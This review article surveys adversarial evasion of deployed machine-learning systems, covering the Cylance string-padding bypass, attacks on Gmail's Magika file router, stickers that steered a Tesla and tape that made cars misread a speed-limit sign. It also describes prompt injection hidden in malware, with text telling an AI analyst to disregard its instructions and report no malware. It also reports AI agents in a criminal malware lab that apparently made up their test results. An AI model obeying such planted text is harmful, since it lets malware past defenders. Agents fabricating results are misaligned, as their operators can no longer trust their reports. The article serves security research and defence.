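# Adversarial evasion of deployed systems: malware classifiers, autopilots and medical imaging

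## What an evasion attack is, and what laboratory studies assume

In an evasion attack, someone makes a trained machine-learning model give the wrong output by changing its input, without altering the model itself. For example, a spammer might misspell words that a mail filter has learned to associate with spam, or someone might tape over part of a road sign so that a car misreads the speed limit. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data before the model is in use.

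Spammers were evading filters long before modern neural networks. Academic interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and got different labels. Thousands of papers have followed, most of them about a model running alone on a researcher's machine. Attempts to fool products in everyday use are much rarer. The best documented involve the Cylance antivirus program, Gmail's malware scanning, Tesla's Autopilot and the sign readers in ordinary cars. A 2019 article in *Science* also warned about attacks on medical imaging. Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory findings apply to such products, and much of the disagreement is about what the experiments assume about the attacker.

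An adversarial example usually means an input that someone has altered, generally by computation, so that a model makes a mistake even though the real content is unchanged, as when an altered photo still shows a cat or altered malware still runs. The alteration is called a perturbation, whether it consists of changed pixel values, extra bytes in a file or a sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

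### Small changes that add up

Write the input as a list of numbers, x. For an image these are pixel brightnesses. For a file they are a feature vector, the numbers that software extracts from the file before the model scores it. Let y be the right answer and f the model. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change (often the largest change to any single number) and ε is the most the attacker allows. To find d, the usual method raises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each input number, the direction in which a nudge makes the output worse.

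A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a classifier's decision. The model takes a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign", and one image scores +0.6. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. In a 100-pixel image that also scored +0.6, the same changes would lower the total by only 0.01 and leave the decision unchanged.

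The best-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats a neural network as if it were linear for one step and moves every input number by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tried this and two related attacks on about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that flag hostile traffic. The attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of input features rose from 12 to 123, which is broadly consistent with the toy model, although at some settings the 12-feature models did worse than the 30-feature ones.

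All of this assumes that the attacker can set every number in the input. Someone who uploads a picture to a web service can come close to this. Someone who wants to fool a passing car has to work through paint, light and a moving camera. A malware author has to edit a file so that it still runs, and accept whatever feature vector the edited file produces.

### Access, and the product around the model

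A threat model states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker without the parameters can design the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and then try it on the target. These transfer attacks work when the two models share mistakes, but they succeed much less often than white-box attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers who knew everything.

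Papers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collected definitions from published work and found that some "white-box" attackers had the training data and others didn't. One paper's "black-box" attacker had no surrogate data, while another's started with ready-trained models for the same task. Two success rates reported under the same label may therefore involve quite different attackers.

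An attack succeeds at the model level when the model's output is wrong, and at the system level when the whole product does the wrong thing after all its other components have acted. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including the repeated queries a black-box attacker depends on, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The sender gets no instant verdict and may not know a model was involved.

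More components can also mean more weak points. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these weaknesses. But their attacks seldom worked on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so a defender who watches for repeated failures has a chance to step in.

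### Do real attackers work this way?

Gilmer and colleagues made the early case that most laboratory work answered a question no attacker was asking. In well over fifty papers they found much the same rules: the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may alter it only slightly. They searched for a real product where an attacker would need a change that no human could notice, and could not find a compelling one. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. As for stop signs, a subtle perturbation takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's model, whereas knocking the sign over takes none and works every time. (A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.)

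Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence of the time for recognising handwritten digits, which held up well against the small changes that the standard rules allow. When they drew a line across each digit at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to find an error. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented, arguing that for security the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and whether other models share them.

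Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a well-known security company's working detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages that imitate a brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was "uncertain" about some 9,000 samples, which lay close to its decision boundary and went to human experts for sorting. The researchers examined the phishing samples by hand and found that the vast majority differed from anything in the training set. A small subset of the rest used simple tricks that phishers have relied on for decades. The companion site to their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages, typically with blurred logos or added background patterns.

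The 9,000 pages had not necessarily evaded the detector, because they were still waiting for a human expert to review them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless calls them false negatives, meaning pages that the detector passed as harmless. The study could also have missed well-optimised adversarial pages, which would presumably score as safely harmless and so not be among the uncertain pages it sampled. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

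A phishing page must fool a person as well as a detector, so Yuan and colleagues tested evasive pages on 470 participants. Three of the four laboratory perturbations left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages, but participants spotted the fourth, added typos, more often. The real evasive pages from the company's data were also easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so it seems that evading the detector made them less convincing to people. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, which probably made them more alert than people browsing normally.

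Apruzzese and colleagues also conclude that counting queries, as researchers do, leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a dollar cost for an attack or defence, and none counted human labour.

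Raff and colleagues checked whether eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, had a target outside academia and an attacker who meant harm. Most did not meet both criteria. A hat with a printed patch confuses a face recogniser, but any guard would notice it. Altering a medical scan takes more effort than altering the patient's record. The Cylance bypass came from researchers who disclosed it, though Raff and colleagues think a more robust model was among the few real remedies in that case. The clear crime on the list was a fraud on a Chinese government tax office, in which thieves took $77 million by passing a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes. As Raff and colleagues describe it, this was impersonation and did not involve a small, computed change to a genuine input. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial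 Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about military systems, where older methods of hiding objects are often cheaper and work better.

Raff and colleagues calculate when hardening a model is worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and hardening lowers its accuracy by z. If every error is equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when z is smaller than A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the hardened model must stay above 94.05%, before counting the extra cost of training it. But this result depends heavily on the assumption of equal harm. Raff and colleagues concede that a fraudulent loan may cost orders of magnitude more than an honest mistake. If a missed attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary error, the hardened model can lose about 48 points of accuracy and still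 break even by the same calculation.

The usual reply to all three groups is that companies should fix a known weakness before anyone has a reason to exploit it. Raff and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that once a company has closed the cheaper routes, the adversarial attack becomes the cheapest one left, and that governments, banks and firms whose models go into other firms' products should act early. The strength of the reply probably depends on how fast the defender can respond. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who sees the attack first can train on it. A vendor that updates its software every week can wait longer than the maker of a camera that will sit in a car for ten years.

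### What practitioners report, and the evidence since 2025

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry about who can access their data and models. People tended to have either no access to a model or enough to query it and see its outputs. The conditions for evasion existed in practice, but black-box studies assumed more queries than real systems allow. Some attacks need few queries, so these limits offer only partial protection. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media and online AI communities.

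Practitioners give several reasons for calling evasion irrelevant, some better than others. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists controlled access to data, a use in which evasion does not matter, and doubt that an attacker exists. A company can check whether access to its data is controlled, but its doubt that an attacker exists is a guess. In a smaller sample that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to hardening their models.

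Real attackers do use evasion, for gain or to cause harm. Work from 2025 and 2026 still reports no confirmed case of such an attacker using gradients, but it adds little new evidence. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) state that there is no concrete evidence of gradient use against intrusion detectors, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues, whose phishing data date from July 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the study behind the Gmail case, addresses the objection that real attackers don't use gradients by including one who simply tries random changes and keeps the best.

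### Four questions for every case

The dispute depends on a few facts that a success rate leaves out. The same facts matter whether the target is an antivirus program, a car or a hospital scanner.

1. What access did the attacker need? Parameters, a copy of the product to take apart, a stream of queries and a surrogate model are very different things to come by.
2. Could the attacker control the input? A change to a list of numbers counts for little if nobody can produce the file, sign or scan that yields it.
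3. Was the whole system fooled or only the model? Other software, or a person, may stand between a wrong output and any harm.
4. Was there an easier way to the same end? If there was, an attacker had little reason to bother with the model.

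## Malware classifiers: the Cylance bypass and Gmail's file router

An attacker who alters a malicious program has to keep it working. One wrong byte can stop a program from starting, whereas one wrong pixel doesn't ruin a photo. But the attacker can change the parts of the file that the program doesn't need to run as much as they like, because the result doesn't have to look unchanged to a person.

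Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, give two reasons for the usual concern with small changes, both specific to images. A person decides what a picture really shows, and a person often sees the same picture as the model and would notice heavy tampering. Neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, and 100 altered bytes are not necessarily easier to spot than 10. Criminals already encrypt or rewrite their programs so that each copy looks different. The limit ε in the earlier formula therefore matters much less here than which bytes can change without breaking the file. Most common formats have plenty of such bytes, in comments, descriptive text and disused fields. A classifier may still read those parts, and the attacks on Cylance and Gmail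 both depended on that.

### Cylance, July 2019

Cylance, which was part of BlackBerry by 2019, sold antivirus software that relied on a neural network to recognise new malware. On 18 July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they took about a week to analyse the software, develop the bypass and write it up. They wanted to test the idea of relying on AI alone for defence, and chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain.

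Anyone who had the product had the model too, because Cylance shipped it with the software. The researchers could score any file on their own machine, as often as they liked. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) sets out how the scoring worked. The software first lists properties of a program file, such as how many sections it has, whether its checksum is correct and what readable text it contains. It compares each property with stored values, and the result raises or lowers some entries in a feature vector of about 7,000 numbers. One of these checks sorts the file's timestamp into 3,523 date ranges. A small neural network then turns the vector x into a score s:

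s = g(C · g(B · g(A · x)))

A, B and C are tables containing about 1.9 million weights in total, and g is a function that keeps the results within a fixed range. Multiplying by A reduces the 7,000 numbers to 256, B turns those into another 256, and C reduces those to a single number. The product's log shows the score on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.

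Cylance also kept a list of a few dozen known program families, some approved and some banned. If a file's features were close enough to those of a listed family, that family's status overrode the network's verdict. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added the list as a quick fix for programs the network kept misclassifying.

Disguising malware as an approved program seemed hopeless because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. Text was much easier to change. The software looked up every readable string in a large table, and each match altered the feature vector, so many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text that anyone could add to a file. One family on the override list was a popular online game. Skylight guessed that Cylance had listed the game and later retrained the network to classify it correctly, which would have taught the network to treat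 the game's text as a strong sign of a harmless program.

The guess was right. When the researchers added text from the game to malware, the scores rose sharply, even though the text had no effect on what the program did. As with the stop sign in the earlier toy model, many nudges in the same direction added up, but here they didn't have to be small. The researchers first added about 5 megabytes of text, and a 60-kilobyte selection also worked. According to Skylight, the override list only supplied the hint, and the text acted on the main network. Some later summaries, including that of Raff and colleagues, instead describe the added text as coming from the list.

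This was a white-box attack, but the researchers do not describe using gradients. The researchers, who wrote that they were not AI experts, read the code, looked for features that were easy to change and guessed how Cylance had trained the model.

The score for a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, rose from −852 to 999. The method also worked on all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019. In a larger test with the text added several times, Cylance classified 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) as benign. Skylight ran some of the altered tools on machines protected by Cylance and nothing else in the product stopped them, so for those files the attack succeeded at the system level too.

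Other figures are lower. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gives 84%. The CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that tracks software flaws, gives about 85% in its note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Both numbers may come from tests Skylight ran before it repeated the text. The note reports that Cylance's internal tests produced a working bypass 50% of the time, but it doesn't describe the files Cylance used, so the rates are hard to compare. The centre did not think the gap mattered much, because even at 50% an unskilled attacker would need little effort.

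### The fix and the quarrel

Cylance replied on 21 July. It rejected the phrase "universal bypass" and described a flaw that misled the model "in limited circumstances". To fix it, Cylance added tampering checks to the component that reads the file, enabled the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the problem and had sent the patch to customers automatically.

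The centre expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar tricks harder to find. It doubted the patch would do more, because the remaining features, it wrote, "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from face recognition and road-sign reading, where researchers had fooled similar networks. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make tampering harder.

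On 7 September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the firm that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight had no copy to check. If Skylight was right, the patch had not reached every customer seven weeks after Cylance announced it. Ashkenazy had predicted that a real repair would be slow, telling SearchSecurity that Cylance would probably have to choose new features, depend much less on text, and then retrain and test the whole model. That is far more work than issuing a signature for one new piece of malware.

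Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Ashkenazy explained that the researchers did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability, and that they were studying "pure AI" defence in general, with Cylance as the example. Loeb called this completely irresponsible. In July Skylight withheld the name of the game and the list of text, and it gave Cylance the technical details after publication. But in September it released the name and the list in the same update in which it described the home edition as still exploitable, which seems unlikely to have helped home users.

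Raff and colleagues call the Cylance bypass a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005. A filter that weighs suspicious words against reassuring ones will pass a spam message if the sender adds enough words from ordinary mail. A filter that counted only suspicious words would be immune to this padding, but it would lose any accuracy gained from the reassuring words. Raff and colleagues think Cylance might have avoided the problem if the older work had been better known. They also put much of the blame on antivirus companies' practice of selling to home users, which lets anyone obtain the classifier.

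Raff and colleagues argue that there is usually an easier way to get malware past antivirus software than an attack like the one on Cylance, because cheap, ready-made "packing" tools already hide a program's contents. Skylight's researchers, who had long experience of evading such products, disagreed. In their experience, disguising a program took time and expertise for each file, and packers caused compatibility problems. The game text worked on nearly everything without further effort. It is unclear how well it would have worked against other products, because Skylight had tested only Cylance. Ashkenazy thought that Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on AI to be at risk, but suspected that two other AI-based products were vulnerable to a similar process.

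### Gmail's file router

Thorough malware scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every email attachment, so Gmail checks attachments in stages, according to Nasr and colleagues. A quick check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the file type and sends the attachment to a scanner for that type. One of Gmail's routers is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and classifies it as one of 113 types. Google says Magika increased the number of files sent to specialised scanners by 11%.

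The routing is vulnerable because each specialised scanner works on only one kind of file. If the router misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which is harder. Magika's developers had never presented it as robust against attack and had openly invited adversarial examples. Gmail adopted Magika because it was more accurate on ordinary files.

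Google had also published Magika, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters as the public copy. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, confirmed the match by sending test files through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission. They could then compute gradients on the public copy and know that the results would hold for Gmail's copy.

When the researchers ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then changed only bytes that would not stop the file from opening, in seven common formats including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. Changing up to 13 bytes still fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes they always succeeded. Thirteen bytes is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes, but it is nearly 1% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, which is in line with attacks on other kinds of model. The researchers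 checked only the files in their final demonstration to confirm that the altered malware still did its harm.

That demonstration is the only evidence about Gmail as a whole, and it involved one file. Gmail also routes attachments by file extension, and a PDF with its usual extension appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, so the team removed the extension. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, so that it would pass the signature check, and altered it to mislead an older type-detection tool as well as Magika. Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the team controlled. It opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the extension first. The 90% rate therefore applies only to the router model, and nobody has published a rate for the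 full pipeline.

The researchers then looked for a defence that would let Google keep Magika public. The obvious option was to retrain the model and keep the new version private. Attacks designed on a single surrogate then worked only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, but an attacker who trained several surrogates and fooled them all at once regained most of the lost success rate. Private changes to the model's design, or to which bytes it read, similarly failed against an attacker with enough computing power. Training the model on attacked files helped against small changes but reduced accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% at fifteen.

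Google deployed a defence based on a secret key. Before the private model processes a file, the software scrambles the bytes in blocks of 16 using one round of AES encryption, which takes less than a microsecond per file. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn from, but more rounds made the model much less accurate. An attacker without the key cannot build a close surrogate. Even with 512 surrogate models and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

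In malware, though, changing 50 bytes is hardly more difficult for an attacker than changing 13. Nasr and colleagues concede that counting bytes does not measure an attacker's real effort, and that large numbers of changes, even random ones, can still fool the defended model. An attacker who steals the key or can make a very large number of queries can also fool it. The fall to 20% is therefore more reassuring than the rise to 50 bytes. The defence removes most of the advantage that open weights had given an attacker who relies on the public copy.

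### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out the Cylance and Gmail attacks as demonstrations. Real attackers mostly evade malware detectors by packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small loader that restores the original when it runs, so a classifier that examines the file without running it analyzes mostly the wrapper. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes operators who rent packers to criminals by subscription or by use, while keeping control of the packers and continually updating them.

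In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of four web domains that sold such "crypting" together with tools for testing malware against antivirus products. The department linked the services to known ransomware groups. The Record reported that Dutch police called crypting an "essential step in deploying malware". Criminals can use the testing tools to run a simple black-box attack by trial and error.

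Packing also distorts what classifiers learn. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) explains that malicious files in training collections are packed far more often than benign ones, so a model can learn to treat packing itself as the sign of malware. Legitimate developers also pack their software. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* that defenders often recognise packed data by its high entropy, meaning that the bytes look random, and that attackers have responded with packers that keep the entropy low.

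By 2026 at least one criminal had automated the trial and error. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an operation with around a dozen AI agents that wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, each on its own virtual machine. The operation tried more than 70 evasion techniques, and its operator later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), many of the ideas seem to have come from security companies' own research blogs. The lab's documents recorded rising success rates, but the test data Sophos recovered did not support them. Sophos suspects the agents made up some of the results.

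A newer kind of evasion targets the language models that now help analysts read suspicious files. In this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the malware that doesn't affect how the program runs but that the model may follow as instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a half-finished program named Skynet that was uploaded anonymously to the scanning site VirusTotal in June 2025. Its text instructed the model to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis.

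Others have kept trying. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SentinelLabs found prompt injection in a macOS backdoor linked to North Korea. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. The scanner did not have to call the file safe for this to work.

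*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. This study by Cisco's security group Talos covered 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's own tests, the most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a better result than Skynet's two failures, but it doesn't measure success against real victims. Criminals copy the idea freely. One comment, written to convince AI tools that a script only generated prime numbers, appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. Adding such text takes almost no effort, so it can be worth including even if it rarely works. But the language model has to be able to read the text, so an ordinary text search can find it too.

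## Driver assistance: road stickers, a taped speed-limit sign and tests on recent cars

A malware scanner receives exactly the bytes the attacker chose, but a car's camera captures an altered sign or road repeatedly from changing distances and angles. A pattern that works in one frame may therefore fail in the next. Researchers testing these attacks on real cars have mostly targeted driver assistance systems, which steer, brake or warn while a human driver remains responsible.

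### Tesla's Autopilot, March 2019

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes three experiments on the vision software of a Tesla Model S 75, version 2018.6.1. The researchers already knew how to break into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and they used this root access to feed in their own images and read the results. They also used it to steer the car with a gamepad, but that was ordinary hacking, and Tesla has since fixed the vulnerability.

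The camera attacks did not require breaking into the target car. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a follow-up by Jing, Tang and colleagues on the same model and software, assumes that the attacker owns a similar Tesla and develops the attack on it. As with Cylance, the attacker needs a copy of the product and the skill to access its internals.

The first experiment targeted the wipers, which this Tesla controls with a wide-angle camera and a neural network instead of an ordinary rain sensor. The network scores how likely the windscreen is to be wet, from 0 to 1. The researchers could not read its parameters, so they ran a black-box search on the car itself. They added 50 random noise patterns to a dry image, scored each result and repeatedly shifted the patterns towards the highest-scoring ones. One search produced an image that looked almost identical to the original but raised the score from 0.0113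 to 0.8204, and the wipers started working very fast.

But the researchers had fed that image directly into the software, bypassing the camera. For a physical test, they put a screen in view of the camera and again used the car's own score to search for an image to display. Random speckle hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve such fine detail. A texture resembling water had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The researchers envisaged using a roadside screen or the advertising displays on the back of Chinese taxis. Tesla objected that the test screen had stood directly in front of the windscreen, "not a real-world situation that drivers would face".

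In the second experiment, the team tried to hide a lane line. Heavy digital noise along the line removed it from the software's output, but lighter noise made almost no difference. On a real road, patches around the left line made it disappear from the car's display. Even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

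This gave them the idea for the third experiment, since a model that can recognise a lane line from a few worn fragments might also mistake unrelated marks for one. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, placed so that the software would detect them as a continuation of the line on the car's right. With automatic steering on, the car followed them towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

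This was a system-level success, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't tell how often the attack works. The researchers found that the steering depended only on the lane lines the cameras had detected. They wrote that a car that could recognise an oncoming lane should have ignored the false line. Jing and colleagues likewise blame an over-sensitive detector. They used a computer search to find markings that a person would hardly notice but that the software detected as a clear lane.

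Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies along with the research. Tesla called the sticker attack "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. It did not dispute that the attack had worked. (Tencent was developing self-driving systems of its own, which, as Schrader (2019), in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, points out, gave it an extra reason to look for faults in Tesla's.)

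Tesla's answer depends on the driver reacting in time. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that their road patches could cause a 100% collision rate against automated lane centring in different scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* that those patches could push a car out of its lane before a driver could react.

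That answer fails for driverless cars, which have no driver to take over. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies, that driverless taxis now operate in several cities. But the Keen Lab result doesn't necessarily apply to them. The Tesla in the experiment followed only the lines detected by camera, whereas driverless cars increasingly combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

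### A strip of tape, February 2020

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began with attacks from the academic literature and ended with an attack that used a piece of electrical tape. The security company's researchers first built their own webcam-based sign classifier. They computed stickers that made it classify a stop sign as an "added lane" sign, although it performed well when stickers were placed randomly. They then switched to speed-limit signs, because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, and got the classifier to read 35 mph as 45.

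The researchers next tried the stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had a camera system from Mobileye, a supplier owned by Intel, with its EyeQ3 chip. The transfer attack worked almost immediately, and the camera system read 35 as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. The system still read 85 when they had gone from four stickers to one strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

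By this point the attack relied so little on the original computation that someone with tape and access to such a car could probably have found it by hand. The commercial product was easier to fool than the laboratory model, a webcam classifier that had needed several stickers in exact positions.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) stayed closer to the laboratory method in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. Working at the car-electronics company Harman, they used their own classifier to design whole speed-limit signs, which they then printed. They limited the changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage. They first guessed that fewer than 5% of these signs would transfer, and in drive-by tests some fooled a real car's sign reader.

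A misread sign is dangerous only if the car acts on it, and the Teslas in McAfee's test could set their cruise control to the speed limit their camera read. McAfee could make a car act on the misread sign only with the first version of this feature, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever that turns it on. The car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

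McAfee told both companies about its findings in autumn 2019, and neither planned to fix the older cars. TechSpot reports that Tesla said it would not fix hardware problems on that generation. Cylance, by contrast, had released a patch within days.

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a person, and that it had designed the system to support human drivers. It told CBS News that self-driving cars would check their cameras against other data, such as maps (*Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*). According to Digital Trends, Intel disputed that this was an adversarial attack.

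On the usual definition, the taped sign is an adversarial example only if people still read it as 35. The Drive reports that McAfee had looked for changes that would leave the sign easy for people to read, and McAfee writes that many who saw it did not notice the tape. Neither company reported a test with drivers. Even a driver who misread the digit would probably doubt a limit of 85 on a road built for 35, a check that the cruise control lacked.

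McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time". The roboticist Missy Cummings was more worried. She told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, that an attacker doesn't have to get into the car's computer: "you just have to access the world that we're in". That is true of both the tape and the Keen Lab stickers, although in each case the researchers had a car to practise on.

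### Four recent cars

McAfee and Keen Lab both worked with Teslas that are now old. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

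Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the software, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The inventors of each had shown that it could transfer between models in the physical world. The team designed each attack on two surrogate models, which made 30 combinations across five pairings of car and sign.

In 28 of the 30 cases, the car displayed the correct sign on every run. In the other two, both involving the same car, the stickers hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. The transfer rates in those papers were also poor predictors of which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but accounted for one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and failed on every car, although its inventors had reported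 fooling a commercial car of an unnamed model.

Wang and colleagues tested each combination only three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so a single combination with no successes is weak evidence, though 28 of them together are much stronger. None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks, and their versions may differ from the originals. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate looks high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

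### Why hiding a sign is harder than planting one

Wang and colleagues noticed that what the cars displayed could differ from what the camera was detecting at that moment. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, because they had stored the sign and its position and cleared the record only after passing that position.

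With this kind of memory, one correct reading anywhere on the approach defeats an attacker who is trying to hide a sign. For an attacker who is trying to plant a false sign, one wrong reading is enough. Suppose the car gets m separate looks, and the attack works on each look with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

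If a car looks at a sign ten times as it approaches, a sticker that works on 90% of looks hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A false sign that works on only 10% of looks gets into the car's memory on 65% of approaches.

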